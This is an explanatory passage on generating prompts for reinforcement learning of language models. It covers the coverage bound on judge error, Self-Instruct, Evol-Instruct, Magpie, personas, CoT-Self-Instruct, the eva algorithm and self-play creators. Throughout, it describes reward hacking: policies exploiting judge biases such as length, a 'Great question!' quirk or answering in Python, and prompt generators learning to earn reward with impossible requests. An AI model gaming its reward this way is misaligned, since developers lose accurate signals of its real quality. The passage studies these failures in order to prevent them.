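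Training on a broad range of prompts is best suited to suppressing exploits tied to one topic, but it could reinforce a more general strategy. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores this possibility with a toy model of reward-seeking, in which a policy reasons about how its answer will be scored and acts accordingly. In the model, the policy attempts each task using either this reasoning or skills particular to that task. If the reasoning transfers between tasks and the skills do not, each added task strengthens the reasoning across all tasks but strengthens only the skills particular to that task.

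In this model, reward-seeking takes over once the number of different tasks passes a critical level. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks this takes, and *Physics of RL* reports that the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The simulations covered up to 10,000 tasks and assumed that reward-seeking improves scores on average and transfers at least as well as the particular skills do. One commenter replied that if reward-seeking depends on those skills in each task, training should not favour it. The post also warns against taking the model's details too seriously. Still, a broad set of prompts could eliminate many narrow tricks while making it more worthwhile for the policy to work out what the judge likes.

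### The coverage bound

Whether added prompts help or hurt depends heavily on how accurate the judge is on them. If the judge's training data represent the new prompts well enough, a standard inequality bounds its error on them.

Let P be the distribution of prompts and answers from which the judge's training data came, and let Q be the distribution of prompts and answers in the policy's training. The judge's error e(x, y) is its score minus the true reward, after removing any constant that applies to all answers to a prompt. Let ε be the average of e² over fresh samples from P. The density ratio w(x, y) = Q(x, y)/P(x, y) measures how many times more common a prompt–answer pair is in the policy's training than in the judge's. Averaging over Q is the same as averaging over P with weights w, so

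E_Q|e| = E_P[ w · |e| ] ≤ √( E_P[w²] · E_P[e²] ) = √(C · ε).

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, under which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the factors' mean squares. C, the mean squared density ratio, equals 1 if the policy's data have the same distribution as the judge's, and grows as the policy moves to pairs that are rare in the judge's data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves this bound and interprets √C as an amplification factor for the judge's error.

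Suppose 90% of the judge's prompts were about recipes and 10% about tax, and the policy trains on equal numbers of each. Assume for now that the answers to each prompt have the same distribution in both datasets. The density ratio is 0.56 for recipes and 5 for tax, so C = 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78. If ε is 0.04, a typical error of 0.2 points, the judge's mean absolute error on the policy's data can be at most √(2.78 × 0.04) = 0.33. A judge that is off by 0.6 on tax and 0.07 on recipes reaches this limit, so no tighter limit would hold for every judge.

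If only 1% of the judge's prompts are about tax, the limit rises to 1.0. If none are, the density ratio for tax involves division by zero and the bound no longer applies. The judge could then make no errors on new prompts of the kind it trained on and still be wrong about tax by any amount. Generated prompts are especially likely to cause this because developers often generate them to cover topics missing from their existing data. Nearly every new prompt is worded differently from those in the judge's dataset, but the bound still covers it if the source of that dataset could have produced it. In practice, no one knows the probabilities in the density ratio for natural text, so developers can use the bound to reason about coverage but can rarely calculate it.

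The density ratio separates into two factors:

w(x, y) = [ D(x) / D_J(x) ] × [ π(y|x) / μ(y|x) ].

D_J is the distribution of the judge's training prompts, and μ is the distribution of the answers it trained on. If the mean squared answer ratio is the same for every prompt, C is the product of a prompt part and an answer part. In the recipe example, an answer part of 10 would raise C from 2.78 to 27.8 and the limit on the error from 0.33 to 1.05. Widening the range of the policy's prompts changes D but not D_J, so the bound can cover a topic missing from the judge's data only if the developers add that topic to D_J.

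With a fixed judge, the bound loosens as the policy's prompts spread into areas where the judge had little data. Spreading out the prompts still suppressed an exploit in the gardening example because the judge happened to be right about the added topics, whereas the bound must hold even for the worst judge compatible with the data. The case for widening only the policy's prompts therefore depends on the judge generalising well to the new prompts, and measuring the judge's error on its own data cannot establish that.

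The answer part grows during training even if the prompts stay the same. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses essentially the same factor to extend a judge's accuracy from the starting model's answers to another policy's. A KL penalty controls this factor only loosely. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but C is about 101, so the judge's mean error could be ten times its typical error on the starting model's answers. The paper proposes penalising the chi-squared divergence, which in its usual form is C − 1, because it rises sharply when such rare answers become more common.

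The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects how far apart the ideal policies for the judge and for the true reward can be. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) derives a limit on the average ratio between their answer probabilities. This limit grows exponentially with the judge's error divided by λ, so halving λ squares it. If the judge is never wrong by more than 0.3 points, the limit is about 20 when λ is 0.2 and about 403 when λ is 0.1.

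### Why low judge error does not guarantee a good policy

The coverage problem is real in best-of-n sampling, not just an artefact of a loose inequality. Picking one answer out of n makes any given answer at most n times as likely, so C is at most n, and the judge's mean error on the chosen answers is at most √(nε). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which the damage grows at this rate. One bad answer has a probability of at least 3/n, so it appears among the n samples more than 95% of the time. The chosen answers then fall short of a better policy's true reward by at least 0.95 × √(nε/32) on average. In such cases, if the judge's average error stays the same, taking a hundred times as many samples makes this lower bound ten times as large.

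A reward model's ranking accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of different quality. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens if the scores of the answers that the policy tends to give are too close together, because accuracy ignores the size of score differences.

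An average also counts errors that have little effect on training. Shang and colleagues show that an answer that scores below the policy's starting average will usually not become more common, so it rarely matters if that low score is wrong, unless the answer was the best one. Some errors help. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer it already gives often, because the answer scores above average and its high frequency amplifies each update. If a judge wrongly scores this answer low, the policy can move past it, and the true reward then rises faster than under a perfect judge.

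Shang and colleagues also prove that errors in judging answers that the starting policy almost never gives have a negligible effect on training for a limited time. The probability below which this guarantee holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The guarantee does not apply to the ideal policy. If an answer starts at a probability of 0.1% and the judge overrates it by 2 points relative to equally good alternatives, then with λ at 0.2 the ideal policy gives it 96% of the time. Such an exploit could be almost invisible in a short run but account for most answers in a long one.

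The harm from an error therefore depends partly on how often the starting model already gives the overrated answer. With the same judge, new prompts are riskier if the starting model tends to answer them in ways the judge overrates. Shang and colleagues used their theory to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to do harm. Across three families of language models, these versions usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

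## Generating prompts from seeds, topic lists and personas

Developers can use the same methods to generate prompts for the policy and for the judge. Researchers developed most of these methods for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so the original pipelines also generate an answer to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, so developers need only the prompts.

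### Self-Instruct and its early descendants

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, their program drew eight instructions at random from the pool, six written by people and two generated in earlier steps. It showed them to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model not trained to follow instructions, which wrote similar new ones. The program discarded any that overlapped heavily with an instruction already in the pool and added the rest. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions.

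The overlap measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and divides its length by the average length of the texts. "Write a poem about spring" and "Write a poem about autumn" share four of their five words and score 0.8. The limit was 0.7, so the program would reject the second. "Give me a recipe for lentil soup" and "How do I cook lentil soup?" are almost the same request but score 0.31, so the program would keep both.

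One member of the team checked 200 of the results. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the generated answer was acceptable in only 58%. Reinforcement learning doesn't use the generated answers, so bad ones do no harm. Unsuitable inputs are harmful, though, and 21% of the instructions came with one. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any. Wang and colleagues fixed this for classification tasks by having the model list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each.

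Self-Instruct tends to produce prompts close to its seeds and to common kinds of request. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) uses a topic list to counter this. The model proposes topics, a program removes duplicates, and the model writes instructions for each remaining topic. This spreads the prompts more evenly, but topics the model never proposes still get none.

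Anthropic brought model-written prompts into reinforcement learning in December 2022, the same month that *Self-Instruct* appeared. For *Constitutional AI*, its researchers started with requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers, had a language model write many more from examples, and trained the policy on both sets. They trained the reward model partly on comparisons in which a language model used written principles to choose between two answers to such a request. Because the generated requests were added to the training prompts of both the policy and the reward model, the results don't isolate the effect of either change.

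### Evol-Instruct

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method that rewrites existing prompts. It started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that Stanford researchers had generated from the 175 Self-Instruct seeds. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote every instruction using one of six templates, chosen at random. Five templates make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general terms with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching material such as a table or code. Most of these rewrites could add only 10 to 20 words, so that difficulty rose gradually. The sixth template asks for a new and rarer prompt in the same domain. The process produced 250,000 instructions.

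A filter removed failed rewrites, such as those that ChatGPT judged equivalent to the original. It also removed any instruction to which ChatGPT gave a short reply containing "sorry". This second rule was meant to catch unanswerable prompts, but it probably also catches requests that ChatGPT refuses. A developer who wants to train the policy on harmful requests would have to drop that rule.

Evol-Instruct adds more depth than breadth. If every rewrite succeeds, a seed has a (5/6)⁴, or 48%, chance of completing all four rounds without being given the one template for writing a new prompt. Even that template keeps to the same domain, so the mix of domains stays close to that of the seeds. An expert also has to adapt the templates to each field. For example, requiring a faster algorithm makes a coding task harder but doesn't apply to a conversation about grief. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving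 for Large Language Models* (2024), the model adapts the rewriting itself. It lists ways to complicate each instruction, makes a plan, carries it out and reviews the result.

### Magpie

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates prompts without seeds. A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed layout, with markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. *Magpie* gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because a language model continues whatever text it receives, Llama wrote a question that a user might plausibly ask. The program stopped the model at the end of each question and started again, and random sampling made the questions differ.

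The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 generated 3 million prompts in about an hour and a half on a server with four GPUs. Generating answers to them took another 50 hours. A developer who needs only prompts can therefore produce them in large numbers with little compute.

The output reflects the kinds of conversation that are most likely under the model. More than half of the prompts from the 70-billion-parameter version were requests for information, few required reasoning, and less than 1% of the data was potentially harmful. Xu and colleagues could shift the mix with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, that described the model as, say, a maths assistant. When they added 150,000 maths, code and reasoning prompts made this way, their trained model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, rose from 47.9% to 63.1%. Without such steering,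 training on Magpie prompts would seldom expose a policy to the judge's errors on harmful requests or proofs.

### Why generators repeat themselves

A pipeline calls its generator thousands of times, usually without giving it the outputs of earlier calls. Each call then draws from much the same distribution of themes, so further calls mostly repeat the common ones. In 1,000 calls, a theme with a probability of 5% appears about 50 times, while one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing at all.

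Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how often a model repeats itself when it has no memory of earlier calls. They had GPT-5 mini write five items per call for 200 calls, then calculated the share of items from the last 50 calls that were near-duplicates of items from the first 50. The rate was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative-writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and three runs on packaging averaged 5.6%.

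Their remedy is a program that stores every accepted item and rejects any new one that is too similar to a stored one. Before each call, it also rewrites the request to list recent ideas to avoid, themes that already have too many items, and neglected categories. The near-duplicate rate fell to zero in all three subjects.

Rejection alone also brought the rate to zero on packaging, but it can only filter what the generator writes. In one run, it left 9 clusters of related ideas, compared with 18 when the request changed as well. Changing the request also reduced wasted calls. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which repeated itself more than GPT-5 mini, the program rejected 30.1% of items as duplicates when the request stayed the same and 11.0% when it changed.

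### Measuring breadth

The simplest measures of breadth count words. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of prompts divided by the total number of two-word sequences. Self-BLEU measures how much each prompt overlaps with the rest, so a lower value means more variety. With both measures, as with ROUGE-L, a reworded request can count as a new one.

Comparing embeddings comes closer to comparing meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists and equals 1 when the directions are the same. Lingo and Chhajer called two items near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.85. By that standard, "smart water bottle" matches "intelligent hydration vessel", although they share no words. For Magpie, Xu and colleagues removed repeats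 using each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbour.

These figures depend heavily on the settings. When Lingo and Chhajer measured the same packaging ideas with a different embedding model, the near-duplicate rate was 0.8% instead of 4%. Cluster counts change with the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of five, the generator without memory averaged 11 clusters and the full method about 18. Lowering the minimum to three reversed the order, with 33 clusters for the generator without memory and 20 for the full method. Near-duplicate rates and cluster counts are therefore useful for comparing two sets of prompts under identical settings, but a single figure means little without that comparison.

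Topic tags are easier to interpret. A language model labels each prompt with its subject or task type, and the developer counts the labels to see what is missing. The labels need to come from a fixed list. When the generator created its own categories for the packaging ideas, it produced 707 for no more than 1,000 ideas, too many to show where the gaps were.

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) found that the measured diversity of synthetic math problems correlated with the performance of models trained on them. GPT-4.1 generated the problems by rewriting ones from GSM8K, and the researchers controlled variety by changing the number of originals. With one original, every new problem was a variant of it.

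That result concerns skill at maths. For reward hacking, it also matters how close the prompts are to the judge's training data, and a set can be diverse by every measure above yet fall entirely outside that data. A developer could check this by measuring the distance from each generated prompt to the nearest prompt in the judge's training set, which would be a crude substitute for the density ratio in the coverage bound.

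### Personas

Personas can move a generator away from the themes it produces most often. The generator is given a short description of an imaginary user and writes a prompt that this person might send. A night-shift nurse and a beekeeper should ask different questions even if the rest of the instruction is identical. Researchers at Tencent scaled up this method with Persona Hub, which, according to *Polypersona* (2025), contains 1 billion personas derived from web text.

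*DeepPersona* (2025) points out that generated personas are often shallow, and a shallow persona is likely to yield the obvious questions for an occupation. A set of personas can also misrepresent the population as a whole. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for synthetic data, reports that a language model alone could not reproduce even the age distribution of the United States. NVIDIA's persona collection, Nemotron-Personas, therefore starts from a statistical model of census tables. A program draws attributes such as age, location and education jointly, so that they occur together as they do in the population, and a language model then writes each person's profile. The American set has a million records and more than 560 occupations.

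Even a realistic persona may change prompts less than a plain instruction about wording. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compared ways of generating search queries for online shops. Instructions specifying the query's syntax produced the most variety by both Distinct-2 and Self-BLEU, although the size of the effect depended on the generator. Both metrics measure wording, however, so personas may still have widened the range of topics.

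### Declared attributes

In the most controllable method, a program samples a topic, length, answer format, language and perhaps a system prompt, and a model must then write a prompt that fits all of them. The developer sets the share of prompts with each value and can check those shares afterwards.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* describes a pipeline of this kind. An early checkpoint of one of its Nemotron language models answered 82% of a set of questions correctly under the instruction "Select the best answer" and 74% under "Which of the following is true?". To make the models less sensitive to wording, NVIDIA combined ten answer formats with five opening lines to get 50 seeds. Each seed can be paired with any of 3,240 combinations of six attributes, including tone, verbosity and the order of the parts. The example pipeline generates 1,000 prompts, less than 1% of the 162,000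 possibilities, but each of the five tones still appears in about 200 of them.

Between 15% and 20% of the generated prompts failed at least one check, for example because the instruction no longer matched its answer format. In training, a quarter of the examples kept the standard wording and the rest used the generated wordings. Each format came with a search pattern for extracting the answer, so a verifier could score the policy in reinforcement learning whichever format the prompt requested. Greco and colleagues report that the method roughly halved the variation in accuracy between wordings. However, it only changes how the same problems are introduced, so it adds no new topics.

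### Ten seeds, crossed

Suppose a developer has ten prompts, all short English questions about cooking, such as "How long should I boil an egg?" and "Why didn't my bread rise?" The developer first removes the topic of cooking from each prompt and keeps the task. The task in the egg question is to give a quantity, and the task in the bread question is to explain a failure. If the ten seeds give ten different tasks, the developer can combine each task with other attributes.

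| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task | taken from the seeds | 10 |
| Topic | cooking, tax, home repair, grief, software, travel | 6 |
| Prompt length | a line, a paragraph, a page | 3 |
| Answer format | free, numbered steps, table, email | 4 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi | 3 |
| System prompt | none, a company's customer-service rules | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 4,320 combinations. If the program draws 720 of them at random, each topic gets about 120 prompts, each topic-language pair about 40, and each topic-format pair about 30. One draw might combine "cause of a failure", "tax", "a paragraph", "a table", "Spanish" and "no system prompt". The generator could turn this into a message in Spanish from someone whose tax return was rejected and who wants a table of possible reasons.

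Some combinations make little sense, such as a request for a quantity from someone in mourning. Suppose a checker rejects 40% of the grief prompts and 10% of the others. Of the 720 prompts, 612 remain, and the share about grief falls from 16.7% to 11.8%. The developer can compensate by drawing more grief prompts. Greco and colleagues warn that filtering can remove difficult or rare cases from a previously balanced set. One of their pipelines, for database queries, rejected about 68% of its 300,000 candidates.

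Giving every combination of topic, format and language an equal share of the prompts over-represents unusual requests, since real users rarely ask for, say, a table about grief in Hindi. This helps to find a judge's prompt-specific errors but makes the set a poor estimate of how often users would run into them.

If the judge was trained only on cooking questions, more than four-fifths of the new prompts fall outside its training topics. Using them to train the policy takes almost no extra work, but the policy then trains on scores from a judge that has no comparisons on those topics. Training the judge on all 612 prompts would require at least 1,224 answers and 612 comparisons, but format and topic would then vary separately in its data. The judge could no longer fit that data with a blanket preference for numbered steps, because some prompts would call for an email or a table.

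### Building prompts at NVIDIA

NVIDIA has used declared attributes to make tasks for reinforcement learning. Greco and colleagues describe about 9,000 tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano in which the policy must return information in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The output must follow a given schema, which lists the required fields and their types.

The program first draws a topic, a level of schema complexity, an output format and a prompt layout. A language model then writes the schema and a document to extract the information from. The pipeline generates several answers and keeps one that a program confirms is valid. Before the full run, the developers inspect a small sample, including rejected records, and revise the design if the prompts are repetitive or the checks reject the wrong records.

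During reinforcement learning, the policy earned its reward by matching the schema exactly. Training on these data raised the Nano model's accuracy from 80.2% to 86.9% on JSONSchemaBench, which tests the same skill, and from 64.5% to 72.1% on StructEval-Text, which also covers other formats.

A schema check confirms only that the fields are present and of the right type, so a policy could pass it with false values. Greco and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if a validator misses an error of meaning or rewards superficial style, the flaw carries over into the dataset. Where a language model has to do the checking, they recommend using a different model from the generator, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots.

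### CoT-Self-Instruct

For open-ended requests, whose answers no verifier can check, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, tested how generated prompts perform when a reward model scores the answers. CoT stands for chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final output. Standard Self-Instruct shows the generator some examples and asks for another. The new template shows it two seed prompts and asks it to follow three steps. The generator first lists what the two prompts have in common, or the main elements of each if they have nothing in common. It then plans a similar prompt, and finally writes it according to the plan.

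The seeds were 4,000 prompts selected from 20,000 in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Combining a story request with a coding request could produce something unnatural, so Yu and colleagues had a language model sort the seeds into eight categories, such as writing and storytelling, technical and programming, and business and marketing, and paired only seeds from the same category. This makes the prompts more natural but, like the sixth template of Evol-Instruct, keeps them within the subjects the seeds cover.

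They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 5,000 prompts of each kind. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored them to select a better and a worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method related to reinforcement learning, then made answers like the better one more likely. Athene stayed the same, so the experiment widened only the range of prompts used to train the policy.

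The results are win rates, in per cent, on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each acting as the judge.

| Training prompts | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 Turbo) | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Human (WildChat) | 49.1 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 42.6 | 46.8 |
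| Self-Instruct | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.8 | 39.2 | 47.4 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 46.7 | 53.9 |

Prompts from ordinary Self-Instruct did about as well as human prompts, and those from CoT-Self-Instruct did 7 points better. This advantage averaged about 9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 5 with GPT-4o. The comparison slightly favours the synthetic prompts, because their seeds had already passed a quality filter based on reward scores. Human prompts that had passed such a filter averaged 50.7.

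Telling the generator to think first was not enough to produce the gain. When Yu and colleagues gave it only that instruction, it reasoned more briefly and the average score was 46.6, no better than with ordinary Self-Instruct. The gain may have come from the longer reasoning or from the specific instruction to compare the two seeds and make a plan. In online DPO, where the policy keeps writing new answers as it trains, training on filtered CoT-Self-Instruct prompts gave a score of 67.1, compared with 63.1 for unfiltered human prompts.

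The synthetic prompts were more complex than the human ones and drew longer answers. Since the judge that picks the training pairs often scores longer answers higher, Yu and colleagues worried that answers would keep getting longer during training. They combined Athene's score with a length term, with a coefficient of 0.2, so that the shorter answer won when two scores were close. They applied this correction to every set of prompts, including the human ones. A preference for length is a shared error, and the new prompts gave the policy more opportunity to exploit it.

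The benchmark scores do not measure reward hacking directly, because they too come from language models. If GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Athene all overrate confident or neatly formatted answers, a policy that learns to exploit this will score higher both in training and on the benchmarks. Detecting this exploitation would require a separate estimate of the true reward.

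## Generating prompts in response to the policy's rewards

The pipelines in the previous section generate prompts without regard to how well the policy answers them. This wastes effort, because a policy learns little from prompts it has mastered or cannot answer. A developer can instead use the judge's scores from training to decide which prompts to write next. The scores then influence both the policy's answers and the prompts it trains on, so one scoring error can distort both.

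### Creators, solvers and regret

Researchers usually describe this set-up as a game between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, which is the policy and answers them. One language model can play both roles under different instructions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes several such systems with a single formula, where they differ in how they reward the creator and the solver.

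The obvious way to reward the creator is to pay it when the solver scores badly. But the surest way to get bad answers is to ask for something impossible. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use regret instead. The regret on a prompt x is the average score of the best possible policy minus the average score of the current one:

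regret(x) = E[ r(x, y*) ] − E[ r(x, y) ],

where y* is an answer from the best policy and y an answer from the current one. Some invented scores illustrate the difference.

| Prompt | Best policy | Current policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible request | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A request the policy has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A request within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A creator that looks for high regret rather than low scores would pick the request within reach instead of the impossible one. The creator tries to maximize regret, while the solver tries to minimize it. If both do this perfectly, the solver's worst-case regret is as small as any policy could make it, which is why the rule is called minimax regret. Ye and colleagues credit the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1951 about decisions made without known probabilities. Researchers later adopted it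 for training in which one program designs mazes or terrain for another to learn in. The rule suits developers who don't know what users will ask, because it doesn't require them to estimate how common each request will be.

However, the guarantee limits only how far the policy falls below the highest attainable judge score, and the policy with that score may be one that hacks the judge.

### The eva algorithm

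Nobody knows the best policy during training, so Ye and colleagues estimate regret from the policy's own answers. Their method, eva (for "Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play"), samples several answers y₁, y₂, … to each prompt and computes

gap(x) = max r(x, yᵢ) − min r(x, yᵢ).

They interpret a wide gap as a sign that the policy can write a good answer but doesn't do so reliably. In the main version, one round has four steps:

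1. The policy answers each prompt in the current set several times, and the judge scores the answers.
2. A program draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to their gaps. A prompt with a gap of 3 is three times as likely to be drawn as one with a gap of 1.
3. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts using Evol-Instruct. Rewritten prompts make up 80% of the new training set and originals the other 20%.
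4. The policy writes six answers to each prompt in the new set. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

Ye and colleagues use a fixed procedure as the creator because training a model to maximise regret directly could be unstable. The scores affect only which prompts the creator rewrites, and the new prompts enter training without a check on their own gaps. A second version, called online, repeats the process after every small batch and measures the gap between the best and average answers.

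### Results on Arena-Hard

Ye and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection written mostly by people. ArmoRM-8B, a public reward model, scored the answers and stayed fixed throughout, so eva broadened only the set of prompts used to train the policy. They tested the policies on Arena-Hard, which contains 500 difficult prompts from real users' queries. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4.

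The starting model won 41.3% of these comparisons, and one round of DPO on the original prompts raised this to 51.6%. The table shows the effect of different second rounds.

| Prompts in the second round | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Originals selected by gap, without rewriting | 55.3–56.1% |
| Rewrites of originals chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |
| Rewrites of originals with wide gaps (eva) | 60.1% |
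| Rewrites of originals with narrow gaps | 52.3% |

Most of eva's 8.5-point gain came from rewriting prompts, since rewriting uniformly chosen prompts gave 5.9 points. Choosing prompts by gap added the other 2.6. Favoring prompts with narrow gaps removed nearly all of the benefit, so the gap does give some indication of which prompts are useful.

On this benchmark, generated prompts were a good substitute for additional human ones. With DPO, eva and new human prompts did about equally well. With three other training methods, eva scored 1.2 to 6.1 points higher. The online version of eva reached 62.4% using 30,000 prompts that it had mixed and generated from the original 10,000, compared with 62.7% for training on 60,000 human prompts.

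The second and third rounds of eva with DPO brought smaller gains, reaching 62.0% and 62.2%. One possible reason Ye and colleagues mention is that harder prompts may differ too much from those the reward model can score correctly.

Choosing prompts by the variance of their scores gave only 54.8%, which is puzzling because variance and the gap between the highest and lowest scores should rank prompts in a similar order. With six scores, the variance always lies between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap. Weighting by variance favours the prompts with the widest gaps more heavily, which would be harmful if those gaps often came from judge errors. The difference could also be partly chance, as Ye and colleagues list only one random seed.

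Better reward models gave slightly larger gains. Replacing ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter reward model hardly changed the Arena-Hard result, at 60.3%, but raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.4% to 56.1%. With SPPO, another training method, replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised the Arena-Hard result from 58.9% to 60.2%. A better reward model improves both the choice of prompts and the training on the answers, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

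### Learnable tasks and judge errors

Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle, assuming that its scores are correct. A wide gap between the scores of the policy's answers then shows that some answers are better than others. If the reward model can be wrong, the gap could equally come from its mistakes.

Suppose the true quality of the policy's answers varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every topic. The judge adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on familiar topics and 0.6 on unfamiliar ones. If quality and error are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six answers averages 2.53 standard deviations of the score.

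| Topic | Judge's error | Average gap | True difference between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.6 | 1.70 | 0.34 |

The creator would choose a prompt on an unfamiliar topic about twice as often as one on a familiar topic, although its training answers differ only half as much in true quality. The method would therefore steer training towards the topics where the judge is least reliable.

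Random errors mainly slow learning down, but a consistent error can teach the policy a bad habit. In the earlier example, the judge correctly deducts 0.4 points for the phrase "Great question!" on most topics but adds 1.0 on gardening questions. Suppose each prompt gets some answers with the phrase and some without, and the answers are otherwise identical. The gap in reward is then 1.0 on a gardening prompt and 0.4 on any other, so the creator is 2.5 times as likely to choose the gardening prompt.

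If gardening makes up 20% of the original prompts, and mixed answers are equally common on all topics, gardening's share of the chosen prompts rises to 38%. Mixing the original prompts back in lowers it to about 35%. For a policy that cannot tell topics apart, using the phrase increases average reward once gardening exceeds 29% of the prompts. Choosing prompts by reward gap therefore reinforces a habit that the original mix would have suppressed.

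The effect is strongest while the habit is spreading. If 10% of answers to gardening questions contain the phrase, a set of six answers has a 47% chance of including some with the phrase and some without it. That chance rises to 97% when half of all answers contain the phrase, then falls to 31% when 94% do. Once the policy exploits an error in nearly every answer, the gap closes and the creator switches to other prompts, so the habit remains.

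Ye and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They warn that as the policy changes, eva can generate prompts outside the reward model's training distribution, and they suggest continually retraining the reward model. They did not test this or measure how often ArmoRM was wrong about the prompts with the widest gaps.

Some other results for eva suggest that the Arena-Hard gains overstate the improvement. After the second round, the policy's answers were 13% longer with eva and 10% longer with new human prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, eva raised the ordinary win rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-adjusted rate only from 55.0% to 55.4%. The online version of eva raised the length-adjusted rate from 54.2% to 61.0%, so length cannot explain every gain.

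The generated prompts also shifted towards maths and coding over successive rounds. Yet accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K went from 24.6% to 24.3% after the first round of eva, and scores on several other tests with known answers barely changed. The policy may have become more helpful in ways these tests don't measure, or it may have learned a style that language-model judges prefer.

### Hacking and collapse in trained generators

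A creator trained by reinforcement learning is a policy that outputs prompts, so it can learn to exploit its reward, unlike the fixed procedure in eva.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as both the prompt creator and the solver. In the simpler of two versions, the creator's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, a rule that favours impossible requests. A KL penalty kept the prompts readable. In the paper's samples, the creator asks about Montessori classrooms at 500 iterations. At 1,000, it asks for instructions for building a submarine that reaches a depth of 100 metres with one small scuba tank, and at 1,500, it asks for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters.

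In some experiments, the game degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With an older reward model, the solver commonly answered most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. The scores from that reward model rose during training, but performance on AlpacaEval did not improve. A newer reward model was much more reliable.

To address this, they had the starting model grade each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and whether the answer addressed it, and added the grade to both players' rewards. Starting from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the Alpaca instructions, self-play with the grade raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.9% to 43.1%, while self-play without it lowered the rate to 40.0%. However, the grade is itself a judge's score with its own biases. Results worsened on a set of ordinary chatbot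 queries, probably because the creator had come to favour orderly, structured prompts.

Safety researchers face the same problem when they train generators to find requests that a model handles badly, so that developers can correct its behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, EvoSafety. The researchers found that a generator rewarded only by the judge's verdict could drift away from the request it was meant to express and still earn a high reward, so they gave the reward only if the generated prompt stayed close in meaning to the original request.

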